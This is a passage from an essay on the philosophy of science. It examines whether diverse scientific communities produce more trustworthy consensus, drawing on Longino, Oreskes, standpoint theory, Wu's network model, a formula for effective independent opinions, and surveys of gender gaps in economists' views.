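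Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, makes a more basic objection to Longino. She argues that Longino's objectivity amounts to agreement about standards that depend on context, so Longino's reason for wanting diversity is political. This objection has some force if objectivity is nothing more than agreement, because including more people might make an agreement fairer without making it more accurate. But Okruhlik gives a reason for wanting diversity that does not depend on Longino's definition. A community that compares more theories is more likely to have a true one among them.

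### Judging the process or the result

Naomi Oreskes turns Longino's account into advice about when to trust scientists. In her earlier work she had judged a consensus by the qualities of the theory itself, such as successful predictions and support from different kinds of evidence. As Miller points out, agreement then did no work of its own, because a theory with those qualities would be just as credible if only a minority accepted it. Oreskes, in *Why Should We Trust Science?*, an excerpt from her 2019 book, gives two grounds for trust. Scientists study the world at length, and they submit one another's claims to social checks such as peer review. The book offers five questions about a scientific community, and a reader should be able to answer yes to all of them:

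- Do its members differ in their ideas, theoretical commitments, preferred methods and personal values?
- Have they applied different methods and considered diverse lines of evidence?
- Have dissenters had ample opportunity to make their case, and have others weighed it?
- Is the community open to new information and capable of self-criticism?
- Is it demographically diverse, for example in age, gender, race and country of origin?

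In the interview *Naomi Oreskes* (2020), Oreskes told the historian Andrew Needham that no scientist can get rid of all her preferences, so a scientific community needs people who will point them out. In the cases she has in mind, women generally noticed what male scientists had missed. She says the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already seeks geographical, national, racial and gender diversity among its authors, though she grants that its motives may be partly political.

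None of the five questions is about who paid for the research, so a diverse and argumentative community with a single industrial sponsor might still pass Oreskes's test. She does say elsewhere that money from an interested party may justify closer scrutiny.

Slater and Scholfield (2022), in *Trust of Science as a Public Collective Good*, point out that members of the public usually learn of a consensus from a person or organisation they trust, and that many know too little about how science works to see why a consensus matters. News reports rarely help, because they mostly describe individual achievements and seldom explain how other scientists check them. Someone who reads one week that red wine is healthy and the next that it is not will have trouble judging whether dissenters got a fair hearing.

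Miller once rejected tests of the process behind an agreement, such as Longino's and Oreskes's, because a good process does not guarantee a good outcome. A community can follow all of Longino's norms and still miss the decisive objection or the better theory. Scientists have also gained some knowledge without following her norms.

In 2024 he still thought this basically correct, though he had come to see such tests as a complement to his own, which assesses the result. For instance, finding out whether different kinds of evidence really converge requires looking at how researchers produced the evidence and whether they seriously considered other explanations.

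Miller has one reservation about Oreskes's view, which assumes that scientists aim at consensus and that their consensus carries weight when they reach it only after vigorous debate, so that even the sceptics concede. Miriam Solomon denies that consensus is generally the aim of science. Each scientist sees only part of the evidence and is subject to different influences, and she thinks these together sometimes produce agreement and sometimes dissent. If she is right, even a long and open debate may end in agreement for reasons unrelated to truth. Miller therefore recommends checking how scientists reached an agreement and then asking whether knowledge or something else best explains it.

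### The costs of more critics

Longino's third and fourth norms, shared standards and equality, can conflict. Equality is meant to bring in unfamiliar perspectives, but Kristen Intemann and Inmaculada de Melo-Martín argue that requiring shared standards excludes critics who reject too many of the community's standards. For example, if anthropologists had required physical remains as proof of any claim about early tools, they could have dismissed the gatherer account without considering it. The philosopher Menachem Fisch goes further, arguing that insiders cannot thoroughly criticise the standards on which their own criticism depends, so they need outsiders who hold different ones. These outsiders cannot prove the insiders wrong by standards the insiders accept, but they can unsettle them, provided the insiders treat them as equals.

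Very loose standards create the opposite problem. For about fifty years from the mid-1950s, tobacco companies funded research that denied the harms of smoking. Longino's second norm should allow a community to stop engaging with people who ignore criticism, but the companies' scientists usually had some kind of reply. As Miller says, an outsider can hardly tell whether such replies are adequate or merely repetitive. The norm works best for specialists who can judge the replies themselves and so least need help deciding whom to trust.

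Daniel Hicks worries that racists and sexists could invoke Longino's fourth norm, equality, to demand attention and resources for theories that support their ideologies. He proposes a principle of good faith, which requires people who want the benefits of Longino's norms to accept the values behind them. These values are that all members have the same formal standing and that reasonable people can disagree. The principle excludes people who oppose equal standing, but not conservatives as such, whose scarcity in some fields raises separate questions.

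Hicks's reply protects participants from colleagues who deny their right to take part, which is a good reason to adopt it. But it has a drawback on Longino's own terms, because a person with repugnant politics may still spot a real error, and a community that excludes him has to rely on someone else to find it. The principle also applies to people's commitments rather than their theories. An egalitarian who proposed a badly supported theory of sex differences would still be allowed to take part, and the community would have to deal with the theory by ordinary criticism.

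Even well-meaning critics take up time. Jacob Stegenga warns that too many alternatives may distract researchers and make a true theory less likely to prevail. Mikkel Gerken adds that people from different communities may use the same words in different senses, or differ in how certain they must be before they report something. A cautious group may then mistake a bolder group's guesses for findings and miss information that its own members kept to themselves.

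Miller replies that collaborators from different disciplines face the same difficulties and have found effective ways to handle them. He also cites evidence that social diversity generally improves group performance, provided that groups manage the friction it causes. The comparison with collaborators is helpful but incomplete, because researchers who have chosen to work together want a joint result, while an outside critic may want the project to fail.

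How much diversity is worth having probably depends on how settled the question is. Oreskes says that openness to alternatives matters particularly early in an inquiry, when researchers might close off a line of investigation too soon. Anthropologists in the 1960s and 1970s had few fossils and were only beginning to study wild chimpanzees, so they lost little and learned a good deal from considering another account of human origins. By the 1990s, medical researchers had much less to gain from arguing again about whether smoking causes lung cancer.

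## Standpoint theory and strong objectivity

The criticism that Longino recommends can expose a shared assumption only if some critics can notice it. Standpoint theorists try to say who those critics are likely to be. They hold that people with little power can often see things about their society that more powerful people miss, and that researchers should begin from questions that arise from these people's lives.

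*Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding 1993) traces standpoint theory to Hegel, who considered how the master-slave relation looks from the slave's side, and to Marx, Engels and Lukács, who analysed class society from the standpoint of the industrial worker. In the 1970s several feminist thinkers independently adapted the idea to relations between women and men.

### Three separate claims

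Standpoint theory's least controversial claim is that social position affects what people can easily know. Harding illustrates it with the work of the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women do most of the work of caring for people's bodies and homes, which frees men in ruling groups for abstract work. The better women do this work, the less those men notice that it is work. A sociologist whose meals and laundry are done for him may think of caring as part of nature and never ask why it falls mainly to women.

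A bolder claim is that some disadvantaged social positions give people an advantage in understanding some questions. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, calls this the "inversion thesis", because those with less power "may, in fact be epistemically privileged in some crucial respects". Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) lists three reasons philosophers have given for such an advantage in understanding oppression: oppressed people tend to have more informative experience of it, more incentive to learn about it, and contact with others who know about it. In a later address, *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, Wylie argues that position makes a difference only contingently, and only for particular problems or domains. For example, an office cleaner may know more than the managers about how a firm treats its cleaners, but that is no reason to expect her to know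 more about protein folding.

Finally, standpoint theorists claim that people have to achieve a standpoint. According to Rolin, a standpoint differs from a social position in that it requires critical awareness of the conditions under which scientists produce knowledge, it requires some shared moral and political values, and a group achieves it together. Tilton (2024) points out in *That's Above My Paygrade* that some marginalised people sincerely accept the ideologies that oppress them. The claim that a standpoint has to be achieved explains this, which automatic privilege could not.

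If reflection is what matters, people from dominant groups can contribute too. Harding notes that Hegel was not a slave and that Marx did not do the kind of labour from which he theorised. She also says that marginalised lives supply problems and research agendas, but that the answers may lie elsewhere, for instance in policymakers' decisions. So researchers have a reason to investigate objections from marginalised people, though those objections may be mistaken.

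### Strong objectivity

Harding uses these claims to criticise the ideal of value-neutral science. When different researchers repeat an experiment, the thing they are studying stays the same but their results vary, which tends to expose the effects of their individual values and lets them correct for those effects. But a value they all share affects every repetition in the same way, so comparing results does not reveal it. Ordinary scientific method is therefore good at removing only the values on which researchers differ.

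Like Okruhlik, Harding thinks that testing comes too late to remove every bias. Values can enter earlier, when scientists choose a problem and define its key concepts, and more careful tests will not correct a badly chosen question.

Harding's alternative, "strong objectivity", requires scientists to examine themselves as critically as they examine their subject. They should ask what caused their own beliefs, including the true ones, and start that inquiry from the lives of people their community has marginalised. Harding thinks this is a stricter standard than neutrality because it covers assumptions that neutrality does not.

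The argument about repetition is persuasive, and it is essentially the same as Miller's concern about shared bias. The exception is that evidence sometimes contradicts what everyone assumes, as when researchers found that bacteria can cause stomach ulcers. Harding would probably call such corrections lucky, because nothing in the method requires scientists to look for them.

Harding is less convincing about which values should replace neutrality. She claims that values which advance democracy have systematically led to less distorted beliefs than others, and in later work she writes that strong objectivity "requires direction by social justice values and interests". Yet by her own reasoning, a community whose members all held those values would have trouble seeing their effects and would need critics who did not share them.

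Harding rejects a more modest proposal, to reform scientific method but keep neutrality as the goal, because it suggests that ideas can be independent of their history. But an unattainable goal can still be useful. Map-makers have reason to correct their errors even though no map is perfectly accurate. One can take Harding's advice about where to look for bias without accepting her account of objectivity.

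### More than variety

Standpoint theorists ask for something more specific than a varied group. *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage* (Jeong, 2024) compares two causal explanations of how including subordinated groups might improve science. The benefit may come from difference itself or from an advantage that those groups have. These explanations can lead to different advice. For example, a panel on warehouse injuries might consist of professors from twelve countries with a wide range of political views. A standpoint theorist would still first want to know whether anyone had asked the warehouse workers.

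The demand is also narrower than a general call for diversity. Rolin says that standpoint empiricists, among whom she includes Wylie and Kristen Intemann, care especially about social positions that reflect systematic differences in power, and do not think every position matters to every project. Sometimes the relevant position belongs to the people researchers interview or those the research will affect, and no researcher has to hold it. Whether a position makes a difference in a given project is an empirical question.

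Harding argues that standpoint theory also applies to the natural sciences, because scientists study even rocks and electrons through concepts they inherit from their society. Scientists may inherit their concepts this way, but it does not follow that people with less power are better placed to improve those concepts. The inversion thesis is much more plausible for research on policing or childbirth than on electrons.

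### Patients and a geneticist

AIDS research is a good case for the theory. *Impure Science* (1996), by the sociologist Steven Epstein, describes how American activists challenged how researchers tested drugs in the late 1980s. Many of the activists were gay men who had the disease or had lost friends to it. Many trials barred participants from taking other medicines, and some gave half their participants a placebo. The activists knew that desperate participants were sharing pills and secretly taking other drugs, so the data were less clean than researchers supposed. They argued for trials that admitted a wider range of patients and let them take other treatments. Several researchers came to agree, and activists gained seats on committees that planned government-funded trials.

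All three claims fit this case. The activists' position gave them information that researchers lacked, and who could get experimental drugs was partly a question of power. They also had to organise and study before they could use what they knew. But they were not right about everything. Some had pressed regulators to approve drugs based on changes in immune-cell counts. In 1993 the Concorde trial found that giving the drug AZT before symptoms appeared raised those counts without helping patients live longer, and some activists then reconsidered. They had learned of a real fault in the trials from their own experience, but they could not learn from it whether cell counts predicted survival.

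Barbara McClintock is a weaker example than people often think. In the 1940s she discovered that some genetic elements in maize change position on the chromosomes, for which she won a Nobel Prize in 1983. Miller cites her case through Evelyn Fox Keller's work. Keller's biography, *A Feeling for the Organism* (1983), described McClintock's close attention to individual plants and her isolation from colleagues. Many readers concluded that McClintock had made her discovery because she saw nature from a woman's perspective.

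Keller did not regard McClintock's work as a distinctively female kind of science. In *Reflections on Gender and Science* (1985), she explained that McClintock rejected any such description and valued science as a place where gender ceased to matter. But Keller thought McClintock's sex had an indirect influence, because in a profession that associated science with masculinity, a woman had more reason than a man to question what being a scientist involved. The historian Nathaniel Comfort later disputed the claim that geneticists had neglected McClintock's discovery. In *The Tangled Field* (2001), he argues that they accepted fairly soon that genetic elements could move, but doubted her theory that these elements controlled the organism's development.

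If Comfort is right, McClintock's work met less resistance than the popular story suggests. In any case, she did not have a standpoint in the theorists' sense, because she was not part of a group reflecting on power and her question was about chromosomes. Her career may show that a field benefits from tolerating people who work in unusual ways, which is an argument for cognitive diversity.

### Whose view, and who decides?

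Wylie and Sismondo, in *Standpoint Theory*, identify two common criticisms. One is that standpoint theorists must assume that all members of an oppressed group are fundamentally alike, and the other is that they take the inversion thesis too far. Harding answers the first by saying that there is no typical woman's life. Liberal feminists began from the lives of educated European and American women, Marxist feminists from those of wage workers, and Third World feminists from those of other women. She thinks each starting point helps explain some aspects of society.

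This answer makes it harder to say whom to believe when the groups disagree. Harding admits that some feminist claims distort relations of race or class. She says the notion of objectivity helps to identify these claims because it separates how a group wants the world to be from how the world is. That seems right, but in practice it means comparing the claims with evidence in the ordinary way. So a standpoint can help researchers decide what to investigate, but it doesn't settle what they should conclude.

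Susan Haack doubts that oppression brings any advantage, since one way to oppress people is to control the information that reaches them. The philosopher Uma Narayan likewise observes that oppression often denies people education, and so the means of producing theories. The best reply is that the same people can have an advantage on one question and a disadvantage on another. For example, a tenant may know which flats are damp but be unable to measure how the damp affects children's lungs.

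Cassandra Pinnick objects that standpoint theorists have not shown that their approach produces better science. They can cite cases such as the AIDS trials, but people tend to choose such cases because they turned out well. A fair test would also count the times when outsiders pressed a claim that proved false, which case studies rarely do.

Lidal Dror accepts that oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression, because they usually have more relevant experience and more motivation to learn. But Dror denies that they have this advantage in principle, since others could in theory acquire much of the same knowledge. Dror allows an exception for some cases where it matters what an experience feels like. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, think the debate has neglected such feelings. They argue that emotions can reveal facts about the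 world, and that oppressed people may therefore have an affective advantage too. Anger or fear might well alert someone to an unfairness that a calmer observer would miss, but it might also mislead them, so an outsider still needs some way to check.

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, defends epistemic privilege, but first separates the claim that a marginalised position confers an advantage from the claim that a standpoint does. Dror's conclusion is a problem mainly for those who think position alone gives access to facts nobody else could learn. Judging a panel of experts doesn't require a claim that strong, because if affected people usually know more about a matter, leaving them out is usually a mistake.

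### Who gets into the room

In a 2020 talk, *Being-in-the-Room*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò called the main claims of standpoint theory "entirely unobjectionable". He objects to how people apply them, often by deferring to whoever in the room belongs to a marginalised group. His essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* opens with Helen, a freelance journalist who had abandoned a story because she did not know what it was like to be Black. She offered him her notes so that he could write it instead.

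But the people in the room have already passed through a selection process. Cooper Union's *Being in the Room Privilege* (2022) summarises the argument that those whom injustice affects most are disproportionately likely to be in prison, underemployed, or among the 44 per cent of the world's population without internet access. A Black professor at an elite university may know a lot about racism in universities but little about prisons. Colleagues who defer to him on prisons may wrongly believe they have heard from the people most affected.

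Táíwò's objection applies with some force to scientific panels. Nearly all panel members have a doctorate and a professional income, whatever their sex or ethnicity, so they may differ from the people they discuss in the respect that matters. Demographic diversity among experts can still be valuable, but it is a poor substitute for evidence from prisoners or patients.

### A group that nobody listens to

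In *Epistemic advantage on the margin* (2022), the philosopher Jingyi Wu shows that a marginalised group could have an epistemic advantage even without any difference in experience. She simulates a community in which the dominant group ignores the marginalised group's evidence, while the marginalised group uses everyone's.

Everyone in the simulation has to find out which of two options is better, as doctors might with an old drug and a new one. They all know that the old drug works half the time. The new drug is slightly better, but as far as they know it might be slightly worse. Each person starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better, tries it if that confidence is above 0.5, and otherwise uses the old one. They then revise their confidence by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of anyone they listen to.

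Suppose the new drug works either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and a doctor is 0.7 confident that it is better than the old one. One success would raise her confidence to 0.78. Three failures in a row would instead lower it from 0.7 to 0.41, and she would go back to the old drug. She learns nothing about the new drug while using the old one, so she will stay with the old one unless someone else's results change her mind.

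When everyone in a community listens to everyone else, a run of bad luck early on reaches all the members at once, and they may all give up on the better drug. In Wu's divided community, the dominant group hears about fewer failures and may keep testing longer. The marginalised group sees those later results and may correct itself. Sometimes the community ends up permanently split, with the marginalised group right and the dominant group wrong. The opposite split cannot last, because the marginalised group would keep learning from the dominant group's successes.

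Wu ran each version 10,000 times for many combinations of group size, number of trials and quality of the new drug. The marginalised group found the truth more often and faster than the dominant group. Unless the problem was very easy, it also found the truth more often than a community of the same size in which everyone listened. However, the whole community did worse than it would have with everyone listening, so the results do not support ignoring anyone.

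The marginalised group's advantage does not depend entirely on having more information. In another version of the model, people were more likely to be linked to members of their own group, and Wu could set the links so that members of both groups heard from the same number of people on average. The marginalised group still found the truth more often, though it generally took longer. When the dominant group discounted the marginalised group's evidence instead of ignoring it, both groups were right equally often, but the marginalised group reached the truth sooner.

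Kevin Zollman, whose earlier model Wu adapted, discusses in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* how hard it is to tell when a network model fits a particular social system. Wu makes the demanding assumptions that there are only two groups, that both face the same problem, and that everyone is equally good at testing and reports honestly. Wu also assumes that the marginalised group has access to the dominant group's results, though many excluded people do not. If the dominant group withheld its results but used everyone else's, it would have the advantage instead.

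The same mathematics describes company scientists who read academic papers but keep their own findings secret. The simulated advantage therefore comes from hearing evidence that others do not use, and oppression is only one way this can happen. Wu offers a possible explanation of the inversion thesis but does not claim it is the only one or the one earlier standpoint theorists had in mind.

### Trusting a consensus

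Wu's model implies that someone deciding whether to trust a consensus should check whose evidence the majority has used. If experts on a drug agree after leaving out reports from the patients most likely to suffer its side effects, their agreement is less reassuring than one would expect from the number of experts. According to standpoint theory, when a question involves power, it also matters who chose the question and whether anyone consulted the people with the least say in the matter. A layperson can often check these facts more easily than the science. The theory gives little reason to distrust physicists on questions such as the mass of the electron merely because they are mostly well-off men.

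Agreement among people who share a standpoint needs the same scrutiny. They have certain values in common, have developed their views together, and may have an interest in the conclusion. Tucker would count each of these as a possible explanation for their agreement. The number of AIDS activists who agreed that the trials were badly designed was therefore weak evidence that they were. Outsiders had better reason to believe the complaint once statisticians who had never been patients examined and accepted it.

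## Why different backgrounds do not guarantee independent judgment

The statisticians who backed the AIDS activists were unlikely to be wrong for the same reasons as the activists. Experts are evidentially independent to the extent that one person's errors do not predict another's. Outsiders can seldom observe this independence, so they tend to infer it from visible differences in sex, ethnicity or nationality. This inference is unsafe because people from very different backgrounds can grow alike as they become experts.

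### How experts come to share errors

A woman from Lagos and a man from Oslo who take the same doctorate learn the same methods and hear the same account of which questions their field has settled. If they later analyse the same data or use the same computer model, a fault in the data or model will mislead them both. Sharing a funder may have a similar effect.

People who find a field's basic assumptions implausible are less likely to apply, win a place or get a job, so newcomers may already think like existing members. The economist Mary McGarvey wants more women on policy-making bodies, but in the press release *National survey of economists uncovers vast gender gap in policy views* (2012) she concedes that including women does not stop anyone from selecting only people with shared beliefs.

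People who join a field with different views may drop them or keep quiet. Javdani (2025), in *Engendering Pluralism in Economics*, warns of a "conformity trap" in which women enter economics but have to follow its prevailing approaches. He cites Zacchia's study of more than two decades of Italian academic publications, which found that women's topics became more like men's as the share of women in economics grew. Women moved towards mainstream fields and away from unorthodox approaches and the history of economic thought. This shift is consistent with pressure to conform, though some women may have preferred the mainstream topics.

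People from different backgrounds may also defer to the same few leaders. Their agreement is then no more independent than that of the followers of Goldman's guru, who believe whatever he says.

### How many opinions a hundred experts are worth

A standard formula from statistics shows how much shared error matters. Suppose that *n* experts each estimate some quantity, and that each estimate misses the truth by a certain amount. If the errors are unrelated, they tend to cancel out in the average. If they are correlated, they cancel less. Let *r* be the average correlation between two experts' errors, so that 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means the experts always err together. The average of the *n* estimates is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

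n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from comparing two variances. If a single expert's error has variance *v*, the average of *k* independent estimates has error variance *v*/*k*, and the average of *n* correlated estimates has error variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number of independent opinions.

One hundred experts whose judgments have a correlation of 0.30 are equivalent to about 3.3 independent experts. Lowering the correlation to 0.27 raises this effective number only to 3.6, while lowering it to 0.10 raises it to 9.2. Recruiting more experts of the same kind hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.30 the effective number can never exceed 1/0.30, or about 3.33.

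Demographic change therefore makes agreement more informative only as far as it lowers *r*. Imagine a panel of 100 men whose errors correlate at 0.30. Women replace half of them, and the women's errors correlate with one another's at 0.30 and with the men's at 0.24. The average correlation falls to 0.27, and the panel is worth 3.6 independent opinions instead of 3.3. Even if the women's errors were unrelated to the men's, it would be worth only 6.4. To reach 9.2, the panel would also need something, such as different data or methods, that made errors less alike among the men and among the women.

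The simplest form of the formula assumes that all the experts' errors are equally large and that every pair is equally correlated, but real experts form clusters. If their errors are equally large, using the average correlation still gives the right effective number for a plain average of their opinions, though another way of combining the opinions can be more accurate. Suppose 99 economists repeat what one teacher told them and the hundredth works alone. The average correlation is 0.98, and the effective number is barely above 1. Someone who knew about the teacher could count the 99 as one opinion, which would raise the effective number to 2.

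The correlation in the formula is between errors, not opinions. Experts who all know the truth agree perfectly and make no errors. So agreement between men and women in a field does not show that they are making the same mistake.

### What an economist's sex predicts

Researchers cannot measure errors when nobody knows the right answer, so they have compared opinions instead. May, McGarvey and Whaples surveyed a random sample of American Economic Association members with American doctorates. May (2013) reports in *Different Sight Lines* that men and women agreed about basic principles, such as that people maximise utility, and about the importance of mathematical modelling. But they disagreed about policy, even after the team allowed for type of employer and decade of doctorate. On most questions, sex was the only factor that made a significant difference.

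Some of the gaps between male and female economists were large. According to the press release, women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to deny that regulation was excessive in the United States or the European Union, 32 points more likely to favour a more equal distribution of income, and 41 points more likely to favour more progressive taxes. They disagreed most about their own profession. Marginal Revolution's *Women economists see the world differently* (2012) reports that 76 per cent of the women thought that academic posts in economics favoured men, while 80 per cent of the men thought that the process was neutral or favoured women.

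However, Javdani puts the sample at only 143 people. If half were women, each gap would have a margin of error of about 16 points. The gap over taxes is too large to be an accident of sampling, but the true gap over regulation could be quite small.

In *Mind the Gap*, May, Kucera and McGarvey (2018) report a later survey of economists at universities in 18 European Union countries. After controlling for where the economists lived and where and when they had earned their doctorates, they found differences between men and women in all five areas they examined, including core principles. The largest difference was over whether to rely on markets or government intervention, and the difference over government spending, taxes and redistribution was small. In the United States, by contrast, men and women agreed about core principles and differed over redistribution. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln's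 *Survey of European economists finds sizable gender gaps in opinions* (2018) notes that both surveys found sizeable gaps over whether women have equal job opportunities. Sex seems to be a dependable guide to economists' opinions on that subject, but whether it predicts their views on redistribution depends on the country.

Javdani surveyed a much larger sample of 2,425 economists in 19 countries, though he estimates that only about 15 per cent of those invited took part. Between October 2017 and April 2018, participants chose between pairs of opposed statements. The table shows how many percentage points more likely women were than men to choose a given statement. The last column compares men and women with similar politics and similar personal and professional characteristics.

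| Statement | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations make too much profit | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| Discrimination holds disadvantaged groups back | 16.5 | 8 |
| Rising income inequality needs serious attention | 9.9 | 3 (not significant) |
| Government regulation of business is necessary | 7 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Hard work is no guarantee of success | 3.2 (not significant) | −5 |

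Adjusting for career and personal characteristics alone changed these gaps little, so most of the reduction comes from politics. Women were 12.6 points more likely than men to place themselves on the far left. Javdani warns against concluding that politics explains the differences, because he thinks women's experience of discrimination and unpaid work helps form their politics. That is plausible, but it also means that a committee using sex as a proxy for different views would lose much of the difference it might have expected women to bring if it chose only women who shared its politics.

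Even a significant gap between groups may be little help in predicting an individual's view. The figures on discrimination imply that about 66 per cent of the men and 82 per cent of the women thought it held disadvantaged groups back, so the best guess is that any particular economist, man or woman, thought so too.

Differences were smaller still among the most eminent economists. In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl studied a panel recruited by the University of Chicago's business school, mostly from seven leading American departments, whose members had responded to 80 statements on economic questions. Women were 8 percentage points more likely than men to be uncertain or have no opinion, but the sexes did not otherwise differ systematically. Gordon and Dahl then calculated how far each pair of members departed from the panel's usual answers in the same direction. Members of the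 same sex, from the same department or with doctorates from the same university were no more alike by this measure than other pairs. Members with the same expertise were slightly more alike, and so, perhaps, were those who had worked in Washington for the same party.

The average correlation of 0.083 that Gordon and Dahl report between pairs cannot be used as *r* in the formula. Their method subtracts the panel's typical answer to each question before comparing people, so an error that everyone had picked up from the same literature would not show up in the correlation. For the same reason, the small effect of shared training is only limited evidence that the panel members judged independently.

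The type of question may explain part of the contrast between the surveys. Several of the widest gaps that May and her colleagues found were on how much the government should do, which depends partly on values. Gordon and Dahl give examples about consequences, such as whether cheaper natural gas would significantly increase American exports. Their panel was also much less divided on questions with a large academic literature. Another possible explanation is that leading departments appoint women who think like the men already there. The panel's answers are consistent with both explanations.

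*Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997) reports a survey of biological and physical scientists in Colorado and New Mexico, in which men saw substantially less risk in nuclear technologies than women did. Neither differences in scientific training nor attitudes to nature and technology accounted for this. Field had a separate effect, with life scientists seeing more risk than physical scientists. If men's and women's average estimates of the same risk differ, at least one average must be wrong, and a panel drawn from only one group could not discover the error by comparing its members' estimates.

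However, sex may be informative only in combination with ethnicity. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, surveyed 1,275 white and 214 nonwhite members of the American public. White women thought environmental health risks were much higher than white men did, but nonwhite women and men had quite similar views. Scientists may differ from the public, but the result is a reason not to assume that "women" and "men" are the groups that matter.

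### Asking about opinions directly

In *Positionality and Homogeneity in Social Research*, the sociologist al-Gharbi responds to a colleague who argued that universities seeking a range of viewpoints should ask people what they think, because race and sex are always indirect indicators of belief. The economists' surveys partly support the colleague's argument, since political ideology accounts for much of what sex appears to predict.

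Al-Gharbi answers that people who want demographic diversity are generally looking for colleagues with different experiences, relationships and interests, not particular opinions. An atheist may know a religion's history and doctrines very well without knowing what it is like to belong to it. He considers variation within a group a reason to include more of its members, since one black researcher would be enough if there were a single "black experience". He does not regard demographic diversity as a substitute for different beliefs, and he wants research communities to have both.

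A questionnaire about scientists' views covers only the differences its author has thought of. When Carpenter removed the dominant males from his group of monkeys, a university hiring primatologists would hardly have asked candidates whether they assumed that such males keep order. Demography is also more practical for laypeople, who can often find out the sex and nationality of a panel's members but not their politics or unstated assumptions.

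I would not put much weight on that advantage when a better measure is available, and neither should a cautious layperson. When we know which difference matters, asking people about it is more reliable than guessing from their backgrounds. Demographic diversity is still a useful precaution against missing differences nobody has thought to ask about, but only if those differences persist through training and selection.

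### Learning from people outside science

Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024), in *Virtual diversity*, doubt that recruitment can bring in most of the knowledge scientists lack. They support a more representative science as a matter of justice, but they think specialties are usually too small for representation to improve the results. In one of their examples, fallout from the Chernobyl accident reached sheep farms in Cumbria, in north-west England, and government scientists advised the farmers on how to handle their flocks but ignored what the farmers knew about sheep. Even in a perfectly fair society, the few radioactivity specialists on the case would be very unlikely to include someone who had grown up on a sheep farm. Similarly, a patient with a rare disease will almost never find a doctor who has had it.

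Collins and colleagues propose that scientists learn from such people. By spending a long time with a group, a scientist can acquire "interactional expertise", which is fluency in the way its members talk about their work without the ability to do that work. One or two scientists might then bring this understanding back to their colleagues. The result is virtual diversity, in which a scientific community can draw on experiences that none of its members has had.

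In the Brazilian fishing village of Siribinha, researchers who spent time with the fishers learned when local fish spawned. This showed that seasonal fishing restrictions were in force at the wrong time of year there. Changing them helped both the fishers and fish conservation, without requiring any fisher to become a biologist.

Collins and colleagues also don't want to treat every outsider as an expert. In the late 1990s the doctor Andrew Wakefield claimed that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella could cause autism. Many journalists gave parents' accounts of their children's autism the same weight as the scientific evidence. A significant minority of parents turned against the vaccine, and measles epidemics followed. Under the proposal, scientists would listen to people with relevant experience but would still decide what to accept.

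Sending an ambassador is probably the best way to obtain rare knowledge that scientists already know they lack. It helps less with assumptions they have not noticed. The government scientists in Cumbria could have asked the farmers about sheep, but they did not recognise that the farmers had anything to teach them. A colleague from a farming family might have told them. An ambassador also usually has the same training as the scientists who sent him, and may disregard whatever does not fit it. Collins and colleagues themselves warn of "virtual diversity lite", in which a scientist has a superficial conversation with an unfamiliar group and then feels able to speak for it.

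### The cost of disagreeing

Recruiting people with different views will not make a group's stated opinions less correlated if the newcomers keep those views to themselves. In *What is in it for me?*, the philosopher Carla Fehr argues that theories such as Longino's need to address the features of a community's structure and culture that inhibit criticism. A junior researcher may have good reason to think that criticism will damage her career, even if a journal is open to critics in principle.

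In a later paper, quoted in Concept Cartography's *the novelty tax*, Fehr and Janet Jones observe that research is easier to publish when it can "comfortably fit into extant conversations". Belonging to a group whose members receive credibility and respect also helps. A newcomer with an unfamiliar idea may have neither advantage and so have to do more than her colleagues for the same recognition.

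The community can benefit from that work without sharing the burden. Fehr calls those who use existing diversity without adding to it "diversity free riders", according to Concept Cartography's *diversity free riding*. A department would be one if it regularly asked a black scholar from another university to criticise its drafts but never appointed any black staff. Some evidence suggests that the benefits are unevenly shared. Lab Manager's *Diversity on Teams Leads to Positive Outcomes, but Not for All* reports that, among 266 members of 105 research teams funded by the US National Science Foundation, the people who made their teams diverse did not experience positive outcomes themselves.

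Gordon and Dahl think personality may explain why women on their panel of economists were more often uncertain. But women might also be more cautious because they expect to be penalized more for an unpopular answer. May and colleagues similarly suggest that women whose views conflict with those of senior men may be less likely to be hired, promoted or published in leading journals. Neither explanation has been established. If fear of being penalized is part of the reason, a field that wants independent opinions from its newcomers has to give them secure posts and credit for useful criticism as well as a place on the panel.

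### When background is a good proxy

Collins and colleagues accept that demographic change improved primatology and the study of reproduction. Early primatologists, who were men, concentrated on aggression and on species in which males tend to dominate. Women who joined the field studied other species, paid more attention to females, and documented a much wider range of social behaviour. Collins and colleagues argue that this worked because the missing perspective was common among women in general, so recruiting almost any women was likely to supply it. Recruiting female gynaecologists would be unlikely to supply experience of a rare complication of pregnancy, which most of them have never had.

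Demographic diversity is therefore most useful when the relevant experience is common in one group and uncommon outside it, and when people keep that perspective as they enter the profession. It is also likely to matter more where the evidence is thin or the question is partly about values. Whether academic economics treats women fairly is a good example, because men and women experience it differently and give opposite answers even after the same training. If a committee of men agreed that it does, their agreement would be little more informative than one man's opinion. If they agreed about how a price ceiling affects supply, the evidence they relied on would matter more than the fact that they were all men.

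## What studies of mixed groups have found

Most studies of mixed groups test whether they perform better than uniform ones, not whether their agreement is better evidence. A mixed group may perform well because one member solves the problem and the others accept her answer without checking it. Two rival laboratories that never communicate may work slowly and still give an outsider good reason to believe a result they both reach.

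### Hong and Page's problem-solvers

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem and a computer simulation about groups searching for the best answer to a problem. They summed up their conclusion as "diversity trumps ability". The mathematician Abigail Thompson describes the theorem and simulation in detail in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) and rejects that conclusion.

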